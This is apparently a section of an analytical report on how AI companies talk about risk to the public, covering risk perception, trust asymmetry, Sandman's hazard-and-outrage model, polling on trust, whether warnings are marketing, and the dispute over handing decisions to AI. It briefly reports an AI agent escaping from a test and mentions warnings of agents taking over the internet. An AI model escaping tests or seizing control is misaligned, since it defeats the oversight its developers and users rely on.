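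### What each message should do to fear and trust

The table lists the predicted effects of each kind of message on dread, familiarity and trust, inferred from risk-perception research on other hazards.

| Message | Dread | Familiarity | Trust in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Rises, because the harm sounds deadly and hard to control | Falls, if even AI's makers seem not to understand it | Rises if people value candour; falls if they ask why the company keeps building |
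| We have safeguards | Falls if people believe someone is in control; may rise if the promise reminds them of the danger | Changes little | Rises slowly while the company keeps its promise; falls fast if it breaks it |
| AI is an ordinary tool | Falls, because the user seems to be in charge | Rises | Rises until the product acts without the user |
| AI will bring large benefits | Falls, because what seems useful also seems safe | Changes little | Depends on whether people expect to share in the benefits |
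| China must not get there first | May rise, because the risk now sounds unavoidable | Changes little | Rises if people share the worry about China; falls if it sounds like an excuse |

The evidence for the benefits row is fairly good, since people in the affect-heuristic experiments judged a technology less risky after being told about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi's headline study also supports the prediction about warnings, though it measured perceived capability rather than dread.

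People who find AI familiar or use it daily seem hardly less worried than others. A friendly advertisement may therefore sell an assistant without making the buyer less worried about a takeover.

Promising safeguards is risky because a company has to mention a danger to say it is under control. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that airlines discovered that "stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing". On this view, an airline that advertises its safety makes passengers think of crashes. The comparison is limited because AI has far less outside supervision than airlines do. Airlines can keep quiet because regulators and accident investigators already watch over them, and passengers know it. If AI companies said nothing, legislators would lose one of their main sources of information about the danger.

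### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In "Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy" (1993), Slovic tested how good and bad news affect trust. He gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. Some were expected to increase trust, such as news that the plant had reported no safety problems in the past year. Others were expected to reduce it, such as news that officials had covered up a potential problem. The students rated how strongly each item would affect their trust, from 1 to 7, and gave the bad news much higher ratings.

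He offered several explanations. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good management mostly means that nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust is also self-reinforcing, because people who distrust an organisation avoid contact with it and interpret its later actions in the worst light.

The only good news in the study that had a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Anthropic's embedded evaluators also come from outside the company, but their role is to check practices and report incidents. Amodei did not give them the power to stop a training run. If Slovic's result carries over to AI, these evaluators should do less for trust than a regulator with that power.

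Students in the study guessed how they would react, and the researchers did not measure actual changes in their trust. A cover-up is also a bigger event than a quiet year, so some of the asymmetry may come from comparing large bad news with small good news. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, but people's reactions also depended on what they already thought of it. People who already distrust AI companies may hardly react to another scandal, because they expected it.

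The asymmetry still makes the companies' position awkward. OpenAI's agents may have completed a vast number of tasks without trouble, which no newspaper would report, but one escape from a test made news for weeks. Companies that have warned about such incidents have at least not denied the danger. A company that had only advertised a friendly helper would lose more trust after an incident.

### Hazard and outrage

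Peter Sandman, an American consultant who advised companies and governments on how to talk about risk, described the problem with a formula in the 1980s and 1990s:

Risk = Hazard + Outrage

Hazard is the danger as a technical expert would measure it, and outrage is everything else that makes a risk upsetting. His list of outrage factors overlaps with the psychometric scales, since it includes dread, unfamiliarity, involuntary exposure and the potential for catastrophe. It also covers whether the people in charge are trustworthy, whether the process is fair and whether those who bear the risk get any of the benefit. The plus sign is figurative, because nobody measures hazard and outrage in the same unit.

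Sandman thought that how dangerous a risk is has very little to do with how much it upsets people, so the right way to communicate depends on which of the two is larger. He advised raising people's outrage when a hazard is serious but they are indifferent to it, as with driving without a seat belt. When a hazard is small but people are furious, he advised lowering their outrage by admitting past mistakes, acknowledging current problems and sharing control with critics. He warned companies against simply insisting that the danger was low.

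AI companies are trying to make governments more worried about AI and customers less worried. Amodei tries to alarm governments by describing a swarm of agents taking over the internet, while Meta tries to reassure customers by sending a dancing egg-shaped mascot to its conference. Seat-belt campaigners did not have this difficulty because they were not selling the source of the danger they warned about.

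Sandman's approach also suggests that a mascot addresses the wrong factors. A cute character may make AI seem less frightening, but it does not give people a say in how companies build AI or a share of the profit. Many complaints in polls concern these things, such as lost jobs and the power of AI companies. Calling such complaints "outrage" can make them sound like feelings for a company to soothe, when some are reasonable objections to a bad deal. Sandman partly avoided this problem by telling companies to give up some control.

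### What Americans think of the companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac published no earlier result for this question, so the poll can't show whether the September warnings reduced trust.

Anthropic's own polling is just as unfavorable to the industry. It surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56% (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts (LeoDex, *Anthropic Survey*). A company has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, so Anthropic's sponsorship probably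 didn't inflate these answers. The 28-point gap suggests that a report from an outside evaluator would persuade more people than the same report from the company.

In the May 2026 CBS News poll, YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. Respondents could say yes to all of them.

| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 |
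|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% | 65% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 76% | 68% |

Most Americans therefore think the companies have both selfish and useful aims. At least 49% believe that the companies want more power and also want scientific and medical advances (78 + 71 − 100). Majorities in both parties said yes to all four purposes, so distrust of AI companies is not mainly partisan. The results also help explain why stressing benefits may not win much trust. Many people already believe that AI companies want to cure diseases, but think the companies have other aims too.

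### Whether the warnings are marketing

The Express Tribune reports that about half of the Americans in Politico's September poll thought that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought such warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither answer.

People can believe that AI company leaders are sincere and still distrust them, because someone who honestly thinks their product might kill everyone and keeps building it is not obviously trustworthy. If about half of adults think the leaders mean their warnings and 74% have little or no trust in them, at least roughly 24% hold both views (50 + 74 − 100). The figure is approximate because it combines two polls.

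#### The case for the charge

AI companies can advertise their products by warning how dangerous they are, which few other industries can do. A warning that a company's next model could take over the internet also suggests that the model is capable enough to handle a customer's accounts.

Warnings can also help a company compete. Quartz describes an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as partly "a positioning statement". Syzov cites commentators who say Anthropic's July advertisement follows a well-known marketing method, in which a brand takes responsibility for its industry's harms in order to look like the company best placed to prevent them. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

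A slowdown could also suit a leading company, because if everyone moves at the same pace, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure them, but a critic could fairly read this as an admission that the plan protects the companies already ahead. The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic went public in November, between the two essays.

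Critics add that strict rules may keep out smaller rivals, which can't afford the lawyers and audits. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and of hype.

#### The reply

Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings that increase support for safety standards or a pause, because an ordinary company would not pay for a campaign that made people want to restrict its product. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they fear it feeds the backlash. Such talk differs from an extinction warning, but their frustration shows that some people in the industry don't assume alarming talk is good for business.

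Some of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and academics with no stake in an AI company signed the 2023 statement. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha rejects the idea that Amodei spreads fear to protect his market position and thinks he feels a duty to describe what he expects. That is a reader's impression of Amodei's character, which is weaker evidence than what he has given up.

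Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that this is a substantial delay because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. If Amodei had wanted only publicity, he could have written the essay without delaying training.

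In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the steps go in the right direction but not far enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate is a reason to doubt how much protection the delay offers, but not to doubt the company's sincerity, because a delay with little benefit to the world can still cost a company a lot. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much this delay cost.

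The charge of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with existing laws. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on the largest developers, so start-ups are exempt from most of them. The charge would be more plausible if the law required audits or licences for every developer.

A warning can easily be both sincere and useful to the company, though both sides tend to assume it is only one of these. A founder who fears AI may build a company around safety, attract staff and customers who share the fear, and so profit from saying what they believe. Politico's question made people choose between the two, so its 26% does not include everyone who sees a commercial motive. The evidence shows that the warnings are not just marketing, but it is too weak to show how far commercial interest affects which dangers company leaders stress, when they speak and what remedies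 they prefer.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand power to AI. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Supporters of this view make a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

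Rivals responded by defending human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished governing people, which he does not want AI to do, from single tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

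The rivals' message closely matches public opinion. Very few Americans want AI to make important decisions unsupervised, so a company can praise human control without losing public support. Amodei's distinction between governing and performing single tasks is clear enough, but it doesn't fully answer the public's objection, because people also object to AI doing single tasks such as driving a car or reading a medical scan without a human.

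Amodei's complaint about slogans is harder to judge. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act on a user's behalf, which makes it harder to describe AI as just a tool. But a user who asks an assistant to book a flight has already decided to travel, and may still approve the booking. To test the complaint, someone would have to compare what each company's agents can do without asking and how easily users can stop them. If OpenAI's and Meta's products gave users no more control than Anthropic's do, his complaint would have some merit.

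### What the companies did and why

Most claims about the companies' messages combine something a company did with a guess about its reasons.

| What the company did | Motive | Who gives the motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Meta gave their assistants cute characters | To make AI less frightening and easier to trust | A branding consultant, cited by InternetUA |
| OpenAI ran retro-style advertisements | To make AI seem human and raise brand awareness before a listing | MediaPost |
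| Anthropic ran an advertisement full of frightening images | To look like the responsible company | Commentators cited by Syzov |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | To improve security and alignment | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym |
| Altman and Wang spoke up for human control | Commercial and political advantage | Amodei, quoted by Mills |

Only Amodei's account of the delay comes from the company that acted, and a company's account of its own motives is not neutral either.

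The mascots come closest to a deliberate response to fear. Lee (2026), in *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety*, quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as saying the aim is to make assistants more "approachable, distinct and trustworthy". Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, similarly suggests that companies are betting a friendly face can overcome people's distrust as they ask for access to inboxes and credit cards. These are journalists' interpretations, and mascots can have other purposes. Companies have used them for a century to make dull products memorable, and Anthropic's orange pixel crab, Clawd, began in 2024 when an employee drew it in code to demonstrate a product.

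The timing of OpenAI's launch also proves little. The company unveiled Dots at a developer conference, and companies plan such events long in advance. The cancelled model release came a day earlier, but this is more likely a coincidence than a sign that OpenAI designed five cartoon characters as a distraction.

*Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) says that executives warned of existential risk for years, then turned to public relations when Americans responded without enthusiasm. Advertising did grow sharply in 2026, but the most detailed warnings came two months after Branch wrote in July. The companies increased both their warnings and their friendly messaging, rather than replacing one with the other.

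AI companies know what the public fears. Anthropic surveyed 52,000 Americans. It also interviewed tens of thousands of users for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, where it wrote that public discussion lacks a concrete picture of AI going well. In the American survey, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes, and Amodei's essays open with the same subject. He made the same argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, at least a year before the survey, so the match shows only that his favourite theme is popular, not that he chose it to suit the polling.

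None of this shows that any company designs its messages around the gap between fear of takeover and comfort with everyday AI. The best evidence would be internal documents, such as tests of how warnings affect sales or instructions to an advertising agency to keep catastrophe out of consumer campaigns. Lawsuits occasionally make such documents public. One has already produced an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide is about what the company hoped to build, not how it planned to talk about it. Researchers could also learn something from public material alone, by collecting everything one company tells customers, investors and legislators in the same month and checking whether the level of danger it describes varies with the audience.
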